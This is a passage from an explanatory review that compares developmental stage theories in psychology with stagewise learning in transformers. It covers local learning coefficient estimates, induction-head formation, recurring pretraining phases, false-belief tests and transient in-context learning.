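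Hoogland and colleagues describe all these failures. They tuned the settings until the estimates were stable, and in the regression model, sample size and batch size made little difference. But they leave open why the method works away from a minimum, and suggest that it may be measuring the LLC of another landscape in which the checkpoint is a minimum. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which uses the same estimator, also notes that its checkpoints may not be minima. It seems safest to treat an estimate from the middle of training as a measure of how well the network tolerates small disturbances, which may not equal the theoretical LLC.

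### Why the theory predicts stages

Singular learning theory predicts stages in Bayesian inference, a way of learning that gives every parameter setting a probability and updates all the probabilities as data arrive. After *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of the landscape with the lowest free energy:

free energy ≈ *n* × loss + LLC × ln *n*

The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose region B's loss is 0.01 lower than region A's, but its LLC is 5 higher. B's advantage is 0.01 × *n* and its penalty is 5 × ln *n*.

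| Examples (*n*) | B's advantage | B's penalty | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A, the simpler one |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B, the more accurate one |

The switch is quick because a region's probability is proportional to e^(−free energy). If we ignore smaller terms in the formula, the odds favour A by about 330 to 1 at 3,500 examples and B by more than 1,600 to 1 at 5,000. The preferred solution changes abruptly as the amount of data grows steadily, which is the kind of change van der Maas and Molenaar wanted from a stage transition.

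A real network, however, learns by gradient descent, which follows one path through the landscape and can't compare distant regions. It could stay in region A long after 4,170 examples if there is no easy path down to B. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference only as an analogy that suggests where to look for stages.

### The rule for drawing boundaries

The analogy suggests that a network should spend some time near one solution, with a fairly steady LLC, before it moves to the next. Hoogland and colleagues therefore put boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve. Their procedure has three steps:

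1. Fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates.
2. Calculate the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of training time.
3. Mark a boundary where the slope is zero. If the curve flattens without quite becoming level, mark the flattest point, provided the slope there is below a chosen threshold.

A program can do all this without further judgement once a researcher has chosen the settings, but Hoogland and colleagues say the result is sensitive to the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and whether the slope uses training time or its logarithm. The choice of time axis affects which near-plateaus pass the threshold, though not where the slope is exactly zero, because the slope on a logarithmic axis is the slope per step multiplied by the number of steps so far. An LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000,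 so on that axis a late pause has to be much flatter per step than an early one to count.

### What formed in the language model

The rule divided the language model's training into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common longer sequences |
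| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In LM1 the model learned which token usually follows another, for example that "ll" often follows "te". It needs only the current token to make these predictions. Hoogland and colleagues checked that the model had learned this by comparing its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text.

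Longer sequences require the model to keep track of order. The researchers tested when it began to do so by setting its positional embedding, the numbers that encode where each token stands in the text, to zero. Before step 900 this made almost no difference to the loss, but afterwards it increased the loss more and more. During LM2 the model also became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens.

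The parts of the induction circuit appeared next. Tests on random token sequences showed two first-layer heads becoming previous-token heads during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads becoming induction heads during LM4. At the same time, the model's loss late in a text fell relative to its loss near the beginning, which is a sign of in-context learning. For instance, the model got better at completing the name "Dursley", which it handles as three tokens, once the name had already appeared.

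But the circuit had begun to form much earlier. Near the start of LM2, the heads that would later become induction heads started reading from the part of the network's internal state that first-layer heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations were in place before any measurable change in the model's output or in what its heads attended to. A child's gestures can similarly change before her answers do, although the early sign in this model was in its parameters.

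LM5 makes up two-thirds of the training run, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during it. The loss fell by nearly as much as in LM4, so the model was still learning, possibly many small facts about language that no single score would detect. The researchers draw no conclusions from possible further divisions within LM5 because the LLC estimates are noisy so late in training.

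### The regression model

The smaller transformer had to work out a hidden rule from examples, each with four input numbers and one output. The output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, plus a little noise. Every sequence of up to eight examples used new weights, so the model could predict outputs well only by using earlier examples in the same sequence.

The model at first ignored the examples. By about step 1,000 (LR1), it had learned to predict values close to zero, the best prediction without any examples because the hidden weights were zero on average. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it acquired in-context learning, and the LLC rose by 149 (LR2). During the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs (LR3 and LR4). Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant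 in LR5, the last 180,000 steps, when the LLC rose by only 3.56, less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 between estimates made with different random seeds.

The LLC fell by 12.3 in LR3 and by 44.1 in LR4. During these stages, many weights in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal numbers, went close to zero. Multiplying a number by zero means the later parameters that act on it have no effect, which would make the network more degenerate. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall, though it's unclear how close to zero a weight has to be before it has this effect.

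Results from this model are also the best argument for using the LLC. More familiar measures of the landscape's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries, and only two were clearly visible in the loss. A researcher can calculate the LLC without knowing what mechanism to look for, whereas a test for induction heads is useful only to someone who already knows about them. However, the LLC gives five stages and curvature gives two, so the number of stages depends partly on the measure, and other evidence is needed to show which division is more informative.

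### Where the free energy account falls short

The free energy formula predicts the timing of these stages poorly. During LM2, the loss falls by 1.22 and the LLC rises by 22.5, so Bayesian inference would favor the end of the stage over its beginning after about 80 examples. But the language model had already processed 90,000 sequences when LM2 started. The delay probably depends on how long gradient descent takes to build the necessary parts, which the formula leaves out.

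The stages with a falling LLC are a bigger problem. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both the loss and the LLC fell, whereas in the usual account a learner accepts more complexity in return for a lower loss. Under Bayesian inference, the later solution would have been more probable from the start, because it was both simpler and more accurate. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of network development don't account for these stages.

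*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) nevertheless extends the formula to networks that learn from rewards. It predicts that such a network will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. This prediction may face the same difficulty, because a long period in which the LLC fell would not fit it.

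### Fixed order and difference in kind

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different starting parameters and a different order of training batches. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. In three of the five language models, the rule split LM5 into further stages. This is good evidence that the sequence was not specific to one run. However, they report only the loss and the LLC for the additional runs, and the similar shapes of these curves don't show that the same mechanisms formed at the same points.

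Piaget's criterion also requires the order of stages to hold in different environments, and there is less evidence for this. The regression models first learned to ignore the examples, with anywhere from 16 to about a million hidden rules in training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* also found LLC plateaus in a larger regression transformer with different training settings. But *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), which did not use the LLC, reports that training settings could change the stages or keep the later ones from appearing in the time available. Its transformers had to learn how potions turn one stone into another. They first learned which four stones a potion could produce, and later which of the four was correct.

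Part of the order of the language model's stages also follows from the mechanism, because an induction head can't work without a previous-token head. This is a little like one of Brainerd's measurement sequences.

LM1 and LM4 clearly differ in kind, because predicting from common pairs of tokens and copying from earlier in the text are different procedures. The positional embedding test is also useful evidence, because it shows that the network had begun to depend on information it had not needed before. LM3 and LM4 are harder to separate this way, since each contributes part of the same circuit.

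A sceptic could object that Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after drawing the boundaries, and that with enough scores to choose from and stages lasting thousands of steps, some score will change during every stage. The objection is weaker for LM3 and LM4, because earlier research had already described induction heads and ways to measure them, and the team chose this type of network partly to allow the comparison. It is stronger for the regression model, whose handling of unusually large inputs changed direction at about steps 4,000 and 23,000, both in the middle of LR2. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these changes may indicate additional substages. A fairer test would fix the scores in advance and check whether they change closer to the LLC boundaries than to randomly placed ones.

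### Coherence, abruptness and mixed states

A single LLC for a whole network can't show whether its parts reorganised together. In the regression model, some did not, since the normalisation weights collapsed first in the final layer and then, in LR4, in earlier layers. According to Hoogland and colleagues, later research from 2025 measures the LLC in more detail, for separate parts of a network and with different kinds of data. Measuring single attention heads could show whether a boundary in the overall curve marks a change throughout the network or a large change in a few heads. In the language model, in-context learning and the induction heads did develop together, but induction heads are a mechanism for in-context learning, so this is weaker evidence of coherence than two unrelated tasks improving at once.

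Hoogland and colleagues put their boundaries where the LLC is most stable, so change happens within their stages, whereas Piaget's stages are fairly stable periods with change between them. In LM2, for example, the model went from pairs of tokens to longer sequences, which a Piagetian would call a transition. These changes weren't always quick, as LM4 lasted as long as all the training before it. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, an earlier summary of the research by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, described the stages as "discrete", but the latest version of the full paper calls them "approximate", a word that fits the evidence better.

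Some boundaries are also firmer than others. Those at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, so they don't depend on the threshold. But the dip that defines them is only 1.57, so heavier smoothing could remove it, although it appeared in all five runs. The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are pauses between two rises, so they are more likely to depend on the threshold. Hoogland and colleagues add that the pause at step 900 may be prominent partly because the model's vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens makes each pair more common.

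The language model meets van der Maas and Molenaar's condition that the causes of a change should vary continuously, since neither the source of its text nor its learning rate changed during training. The regression model's learning rate changed gradually, rising until step 250,000 and then falling, but this may have affected when LR4 ended. Neither experiment used the signs of transition that Raijmakers and colleagues looked for in a balance scale network in 1996. Hoogland and colleagues cite René Thom, the founder of catastrophe theory, but say that this tradition focuses on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, while they study how it changes during a stage.

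Mixed states seem to be normal. The heads of the induction circuit started working together about 5,000 steps before LM3, and a model that has learned to use induction heads still predicts better if it also uses the fact that "ll" often follows "te". A checkpoint from the middle of LM4 probably uses both mechanisms within a single sentence. This looks more like Siegler's overlapping waves than discrete stages, though a proper comparison would require measuring how much each mechanism contributes to each prediction at a series of checkpoints.

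### The missing causal test

A researcher can estimate the LLC without testing for in-context learning, so it is at least separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as Brainerd demanded. But it may not cause that behaviour, since it may change simply because a new circuit has formed. Hoogland and colleagues say they have not established a causal link and leave this to future research.

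Other researchers have intervened in training, though not on the LLC. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics* describes freezing one layer of a transformer from a chosen point in training while the rest kept learning. When the freeze began in certain periods, it delayed later stages and sometimes prevented them. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention improves gradually before the loss suddenly drops, and that changing the attention directly makes the plateau much longer or shorter. Slow learning in one component can therefore control when a sudden improvement appears.

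Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used singular learning theory to study which training examples matter at each stage in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measured the influence between two examples by sampling parameter settings near a checkpoint, much as for the LLC, and checking whether the losses on both examples rose and fell together. If the network is between two solutions, with probability *p* of being in one, part of this influence is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This part should therefore peak halfway through a transition and be strongest for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most.

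Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on a dog helped the network with a sparrow, since both are animals. Later it made the network worse at sparrows, because by then the network was learning how birds differ from mammals. When the researchers retrained the network and left out an example for short periods, the omission had the largest effect when they had estimated the example's influence to be greatest. They also report that, in language models, the influence of tokens involved in induction changes suddenly around known transitions.

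The retraining experiment is good evidence that the same example can have different effects at different times. A peak in influence is weaker evidence of an abrupt transition, because *p*(1 − *p*) is also largest at the halfway point of a slow change, just as a child's answers vary most halfway through a gradual switch between strategies. The experiment also did not change the LLC. To test whether degeneracy itself drives development, researchers would have to make a network's parameters more or less degenerate while keeping its predictions the same, then see whether the next stage came sooner, later or not at all.

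## Recurring phases in language model pretraining

Hoogland and colleagues found the same LLC stages in five copies of one small language model, but Piaget's criterion requires the order of stages to stay fixed across different environments too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests something close to this on 1,418 checkpoints from models that differ in design, size and training text.

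### Three predictors of a model's next word

In "the cat sat on the mat", the unigram probability of "mat" is its frequency in the training text. Its bigram probability is how often "mat" comes next after "the", and its 5-gram probability is how often it comes next after "cat sat on the". These are all n-gram probabilities, where *n* is the number of words in the sequence. Michaelov and colleagues also measured semantic similarity, or how close a word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. "Hospital" would score highly after "nurse" and "patient".

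For each checkpoint, they took about 78,000 words, in sentences that none of the models had seen in training, and fitted a regression:

log of the model's probability = *a* × log frequency + *b* × log 5-gram probability + *c* × similarity + constant

The coefficients show how strongly each predictor is linked to the model's probabilities when the other two stay the same. They changed in the same order in every model:

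| Phase | Frequency (*a*) | 5-gram probability (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero | Stays flat or dips slightly below zero |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off |

The coefficient for similarity also rose in the first phase, and similarity remained a useful predictor for the rest of training.

The models included Pythia transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2. Michaelov and colleagues also trained a small transformer and two small non-transformer models, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From training step 80 onwards, the three models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher.

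The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 reached them later than the smaller one. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each step contained only about a quarter as many tokens. Piaget likewise expected the ages at which children reach each stage to vary more than the order of the stages.

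But the phases overlap a great deal. When Michaelov and colleagues looked at each n-gram length separately, the correlation with the models' predictions peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to five words. The graph looks much like Siegler's overlapping waves. Word frequency also still affects predictions late in training, when the models give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

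The third phase may seem to involve little change only because of how change was measured. The three predictors explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in a model's probabilities when the effect of frequency was at its peak, but that share later fell to little more than half in the largest models. Those models began to beat smaller ones on standard tests during the third phase, so they were learning something the regression could not detect.

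### When induction heads form

A new mechanism could be better evidence of a stage than a change in correlations. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and her colleagues, measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this score changed abruptly in the same short window when induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

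Olsson's team also altered the transformer so that it no longer needed a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence than the match in timing, because the researchers changed how the mechanism forms and the ability changed with it.

Accounts of the window differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give 1 to 3 billion for the 2022 study and report that other models formed induction heads after only 64 million. To find out what determines the timing, they trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and the context size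 (the length of each sequence in tokens). To test for induction heads, they used a random series of tokens that appeared twice. In the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy.

The number of updates before induction heads appeared fitted a simple equation:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

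For sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives these predictions:

| Batch size | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The number of parameters did not significantly affect when they formed. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the heads formed at similar points in training across three random seeds.

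A correlation across such a wide range can be high even when individual predictions are inaccurate. Aoyama and colleagues also estimated the equation's constants from completed runs. After the first 100 million tokens, they saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens, so the timing of later transitions is approximate.

The change was not always abrupt. With shorter contexts the heads formed later and more slowly, and with 16 tokens or fewer they did not form at all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in another experiment many heads became induction heads gradually, and their combined effect produced the model's sharp improvement.

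### What predictability does to the claim of a stage

A stage can be predictable, unlike an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues define it. Water still turns to steam even though you can predict quite well when a kettle will boil. So the equation is no reason to deny that the formation of induction heads is a stage. It helps meet Brainerd's demand for an independent cause, because a researcher can set the batch and context sizes before training and predict roughly when the heads will form.

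The equation is evidence against the idea that a model forms induction heads when it reaches a certain capacity, because a model with more parameters should then form them sooner. The text seems to matter more. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token came up again, and how often the token after it was the same as before. The models formed induction heads when 10 per cent of tokens were repeats and the next token matched 30 per cent of the time. When the two figures were swapped, copying what came next last time was a poor strategy because it worked only 10 per cent of the time. The models didn't form induction heads on this text, although both texts contained the same number of complete repeats (3 per cent of tokens).

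An induction head therefore seems to be a real mechanism that forms in response to particular features of the training text. Its formation could be a stage, but not one that every transformer goes through regardless of its training data.

### A transition in the spelling of Shakespeare

Hong and Hong reported a phase transition in a very small model with 3.6 million parameters. It learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it five times, sampled its writing at intervals, and classified each word as correct if it appeared in the training text and incorrect if it did not.

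Around step 240 of 600, several measures changed while the overall loss stayed smooth. The average length of a correct word rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. For example, the model wrote "y" and "yo" less and "you" more.

Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if correct words are rare and occur at random, and lower if they are spread more evenly. It fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones. They take this swap as a sign that the model had reorganised.

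Gradual improvement would produce the same swap. If each of the 21 words has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a variance of 21*p*(1 − *p*) and a mean of 21*p*. The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. As *p* rises from 5 to 90 per cent, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The swap is therefore weak evidence, although gradual improvement doesn't explain why the ratio for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 around step 240.

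The change was also less sudden than the term "phase transition" suggests. At step 250 the model was writing "to", "is" and "my" among many fragments, and its correct vocabulary kept growing rapidly until about step 400. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested only one design on one small collection of text.

### Transitions inside a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti and colleagues look for transitions that do not show up in the overall loss. They begin by choosing the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply at a series of checkpoints, and they discard any along which the loss did not fall over the whole run.

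For each direction, they then multiply the distance the parameters moved by the slope of the loss on one example, and add a correction for curvature. If the parameters moved 0.2 in a direction where the slope was −0.5, the movement lowered the loss on that example by about 0.1. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each example in each direction, and a program groups examples with similar curves. A sum such as 358 + 267 can belong to one group because of the digit position being tested and to another because it involves carrying.

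The method assumes that a skill corresponds to a single direction throughout training. Kangaslahti and colleagues admit this may not be true but argue that such directions have been meaningful in practice.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* gives another example, from a BERT model, which learns to fill in missing words. When the researchers suppressed the attention pattern that tracks grammar, the model's use of different lengths of context improved in a series of breakthroughs, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

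Other researchers use a statistical model to find the boundaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one approach, which takes many measurements of a training run and uses a hidden Markov model to divide the run into discrete phases. The model treats the run as a series of jumps between unseen states. Like latent class analysis with the balance scale, this method assumes from the start that the states are separate.

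### How much depends on the random seed

If phases come from the learner or its task, they should recur when the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, changes. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia collection, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Performance, internal representations and parameters developed largely the same way across seeds, with some exceptions. Michaelov and colleagues used many of these runs and found almost identical curves.

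*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a study of a million tokens in five training runs. Even sudden changes in the loss on a single token tended to recur at the same points in different runs. Common tokens varied less between runs than rare ones.

By contrast, the random seed affected whether Zhao and colleagues' small transformers learned to add long numbers at all. Broad phases in predicting text seem reliable, while learning a difficult skill may depend partly on luck. One run is therefore better evidence about those phases than about a difficult skill.

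### What a model knows about the wine

Coherence across tasks would mean that related abilities improve together. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two abilities that ought to be closely related. They evaluated checkpoints of Pythia and Olmo2 on short stories based on the false belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that someone else can be wrong.

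In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, and David comes back. The model must then complete "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The right answer is "garage", and the researchers checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions David sees Marta move the wine, and the answer is "fridge". Separate questions tested situation modelling, which means keeping track of facts such as where the wine was at the end and who moved it.

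In Olmo2's 13-billion-parameter model, answers about the facts generally improved before answers about beliefs. This order makes sense, because identifying a character's mistake about where an object is probably depends on identifying where it really is. When the character's belief was false, only the two larger Olmo2 models did better than chance, and only if the sentence contained "thinks". They did so late in the main phase of training. The Pythia models, which were trained on far less text, stayed at chance whatever their size.

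However, the abilities were inconsistent with one another. The 13-billion-parameter model could report where David thought the wine was, but not that David had put it there. It also tended to answer "garage" after "Marta thinks", although Marta had moved the wine herself. Late in training, it suddenly got worse at questions that used "thinks" when David had seen the move. The model may have learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistake, which would make its answers more accurate when David is wrong but less accurate when he is right.

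This drop may look more sudden than it was, because the checkpoints were furthest apart late in training and the researchers scored each answer only as right or wrong.

Other abilities follow their own timetables. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models learn grammar early and quickly, accumulate facts slowly, and remain weak at reasoning throughout pretraining. The word forms that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested also came early. Some changes cluster, since several kinds of attention head can specialise in the same window. But researchers rarely measure how closely abilities are linked. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, complain that studies comparing models with people have paid almost no attention to correlations between tests.

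### Stages that developers impose

Developers also use the word "stage" for a planned part of training. Olmo2's developers trained it on one body of text in stage 1 and moved to different training in stage 2. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then trained it on which of two answers people prefer. These stages have exact boundaries and a fixed order because the developers chose them. A jump at such a boundary therefore fails van der Maas and Molenaar's test, which requires the causes of a jump to be continuous.

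Such a boundary doesn't have to produce a new stage in behaviour either. Rivière and colleagues found that when the question contained the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed from one training stage to the next. Without that word, the model got much better at stories in which David was wrong, mainly after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

The effects of data order can be harder to notice within pretraining. Shah and Varma warn that a model's apparent development may reflect the order of its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions an experiment in which models trained on one task before another developed more separate circuits for the two, so the order can affect how a model works as well as when it improves.

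Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of stage by copying a checkpoint just before the training data changes. One copy would continue training on the old data and the other would train on the new data. If both copies changed in the same way, the new data would not be the cause.

### Whether the order comes from the learner or from text

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the phases they found may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. A model can estimate how common "mat" is after reading relatively little, but it may have to read an enormous amount to see "cat sat on the mat" more than once or twice. Almost any learner would therefore do well to start with word frequency, much as McClelland's balance scale network started with weight.

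The agreement between three designs supports this explanation, and the agreement between two bodies of text makes it unlikely that the phases are an accident of data order. But both bodies of text are mostly English with similar statistics, and all the models learned by gradient descent, so the study can't show whether the order of the phases comes from the text or from gradient descent. In the BERT model with the suppressed attention pattern, breakthroughs went from long contexts to short ones. That model had a different task and the researchers had interfered with it, but its results show that short contexts needn't always come first.

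A better test would change the text itself, as Aoyama and colleagues did for induction heads. If a model trained on text with constantly recurring long phrases and nearly equal single-word frequencies still learned those frequencies first, the order would have more to do with the learner.

### Pretraining phases and the stage criteria

Fixed order is the criterion that pretraining phases meet best, because models of several designs and sizes learn word frequencies first and then longer word patterns. The evidence comes from small or openly released models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, because researchers need early checkpoints. Even some open models lack these. For example, the first OLMo checkpoint was saved after 4 billion tokens of training, probably too late to catch induction heads forming.

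An induction head differs in kind from a count of common phrases, but the shift from short phrases to longer ones is more a matter of degree. Changes are only weakly coordinated across tasks, and how abrupt they are depends on the measure and on the length of the training sequences. Models normally mix earlier and later strategies, and they still rely on word frequency long after they have learned longer patterns. Of the changes discussed here, the formation of induction heads has the best evidence for independent causes, because researchers can speed it up, delay it or prevent it by changing how they train the model.

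## In-context learning that appears and fades

A network can form induction heads, use them for in-context learning, and later stop doing so. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces this change in a small transformer to the parts of the network responsible. The network had two strategies for the same task, and their influence rose and fell much like the curves in Siegler's graph.

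### Two ways to label a character

The transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and learned to label images of handwritten characters. The researchers got 12,800 kinds of character by flipping and rotating those in a smaller collection. Each kind had 20 images and its own fixed label.

In each training sequence, the network saw two labeled images and then had to label a third, which always showed the same kind of character as one of the first two. The network could find the matching character and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It could also learn during training which label belongs to which character and store this in its parameters.

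Both methods give the right answer on the training sequences, so the network's accuracy there can't show which one it is using. As Siegler did with the balance scale, Singh and colleagues used test problems on which the methods give different results:

| Test | What is different from training | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The labels are 0 and 1, so stored labels are useless | In-context learning |
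| No matching label | Neither the character nor its label appears earlier in the sequence | Labelling purely from stored knowledge |
| Label without its character | The right label appears, but next to a different character | Use of stored knowledge, possibly helped by the labels in the sequence |
| Swapped labels | The two labels have changed places | In-context learning outweighs stored knowledge |

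The swapped labels are the most informative. Suppose character A always had label 24 in training and character B always had 25. The test sequence pairs A with 25 and B with 24, and the network must then label another A. It will answer 25 if it copies from the context and 24 if it relies on stored knowledge. In-context learning dominates if the share of answers that match the context is near 100 per cent, and stored knowledge dominates if it is near zero.

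### From one strategy to the other

Earlier research had contrasted in-context learning with labelling purely from stored knowledge, but Singh and colleagues found almost no labelling of the second kind. Even after a much longer training run, the network got only 0.08 per cent of answers right when the correct label was missing from the sequence. But by the end of ordinary training, if the sequence contained the correct label next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the sequence 98.7 per cent of the time.

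The network had learned a hybrid strategy. It uses stored knowledge to identify which label in the sequence belongs to the third image, then copies that label regardless of the character next to it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (weights are parameters).

In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, while the score on the swapped-label test fell from its peak, through 50 per cent, to near zero. Using other random seeds changed the timing but not the general shape of the curves.

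Other networks also lose in-context learning. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a model learned to sort points into five classes using examples in its input. When it could also memorise the answers, its accuracy on new tasks rose and then slowly declined.

In the character task, the network first used a strategy that works on unfamiliar labels and later relied on one that needs familiar characters. Siegler's usual sequence runs from crude strategies to advanced ones, but a network's last strategy is only the one its training eventually favours, and it may be less general than the one before.

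### How the two strategies share heads

In-context learning in this network uses induction heads in the second layer. First-layer heads add information about each image to the label after it, and the induction heads copy the label whose added information matches the third image.

In the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads do nearly the same thing, but the first-layer heads now give each label information from itself instead of from the image before it. The second layer can then match the third image to the label it was paired with in training.

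Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they put the fully trained second layer into earlier checkpoints, those from after the initial period of learning behaved much as they had with their own second layer. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The change in strategy therefore took place mainly in the first layer.

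Sharing the second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it eventually fades. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly when they gave it a second layer that had finished training on the original task and so had developed for another strategy.

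But that second layer had once been part of an in-context mechanism, so it might have kept something from that period. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. They call the influence of a later strategy on an earlier one "backwards hysteresis". This is not hysteresis in van der Maas and Molenaar's sense, because Singh and colleagues did not reverse a condition.

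The hybrid strategy that replaces in-context learning can develop without it, although in-context learning normally comes first. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on much the same schedule.

### A model of help and hindrance

Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model. Each strategy needs three components, and the two strategies share two of them, which stand for the second layer. Each also has one component of its own, which stands for what the first layer has to do. The loss is:

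loss = (in-context error + 0.1) × hybrid error + competition penalty

Training can lower the loss by reducing either error. Improving a shared component helps both strategies, but the penalty grows if both separate components are strong, because the first layer can't fully do both jobs. The hybrid strategy's separate component has 160 numbers to learn, compared with 20 for the in-context strategy's, so the hybrid component develops more slowly.

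The 0.1 determines which strategy lasts. Without the penalty, if both errors begin at 1, the loss is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. If only the in-context error falls to zero, the loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so training can still improve the model. If the hybrid error falls to zero, the loss is also zero. In simulations, the in-context strategy formed first and then faded as the slower strategy caught up, but it stayed when the 0.1 was removed.

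This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning in the real network. Normally, the matching character in the sequence is a different image from the third one, so the network has to recognise that both show the same kind of character, whereas the label never varies. When Singh and colleagues used the same image both times, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a larger, 12-layer transformer, but that comparison is less complete because in-context learning had begun to fade but had not disappeared by the end of the larger model's ordinary training.

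The successful prediction is better evidence for the model than its fit to the original curves, because the researchers chose the model's settings to produce those curves. But the result depends on the design of the network and the data. In-context learning appeared in the two-layer transformer only with a particular way of encoding positions, and it didn't appear when the data had 1,600 kinds of character with five images of each. When the researchers added the processing layers that most transformers have between their attention layers, in-context learning in one setting faded and later came back.

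### Predicting the mixture from fit and complexity

Singh and colleagues explain how two particular strategies interact. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask why a network would use one strategy rather than another at a given point in training. They studied three kinds of task, the simplest involving drawing balls from urns.

Each urn contains several types of ball in its own proportions. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. A memorising strategy infers which training urn the balls probably came from, then uses that urn's proportions. A generalising strategy estimates the proportions from the balls drawn so far, without assuming that the urn is familiar. Memorising usually gives better predictions for the training urns, but generalising works better for new ones.

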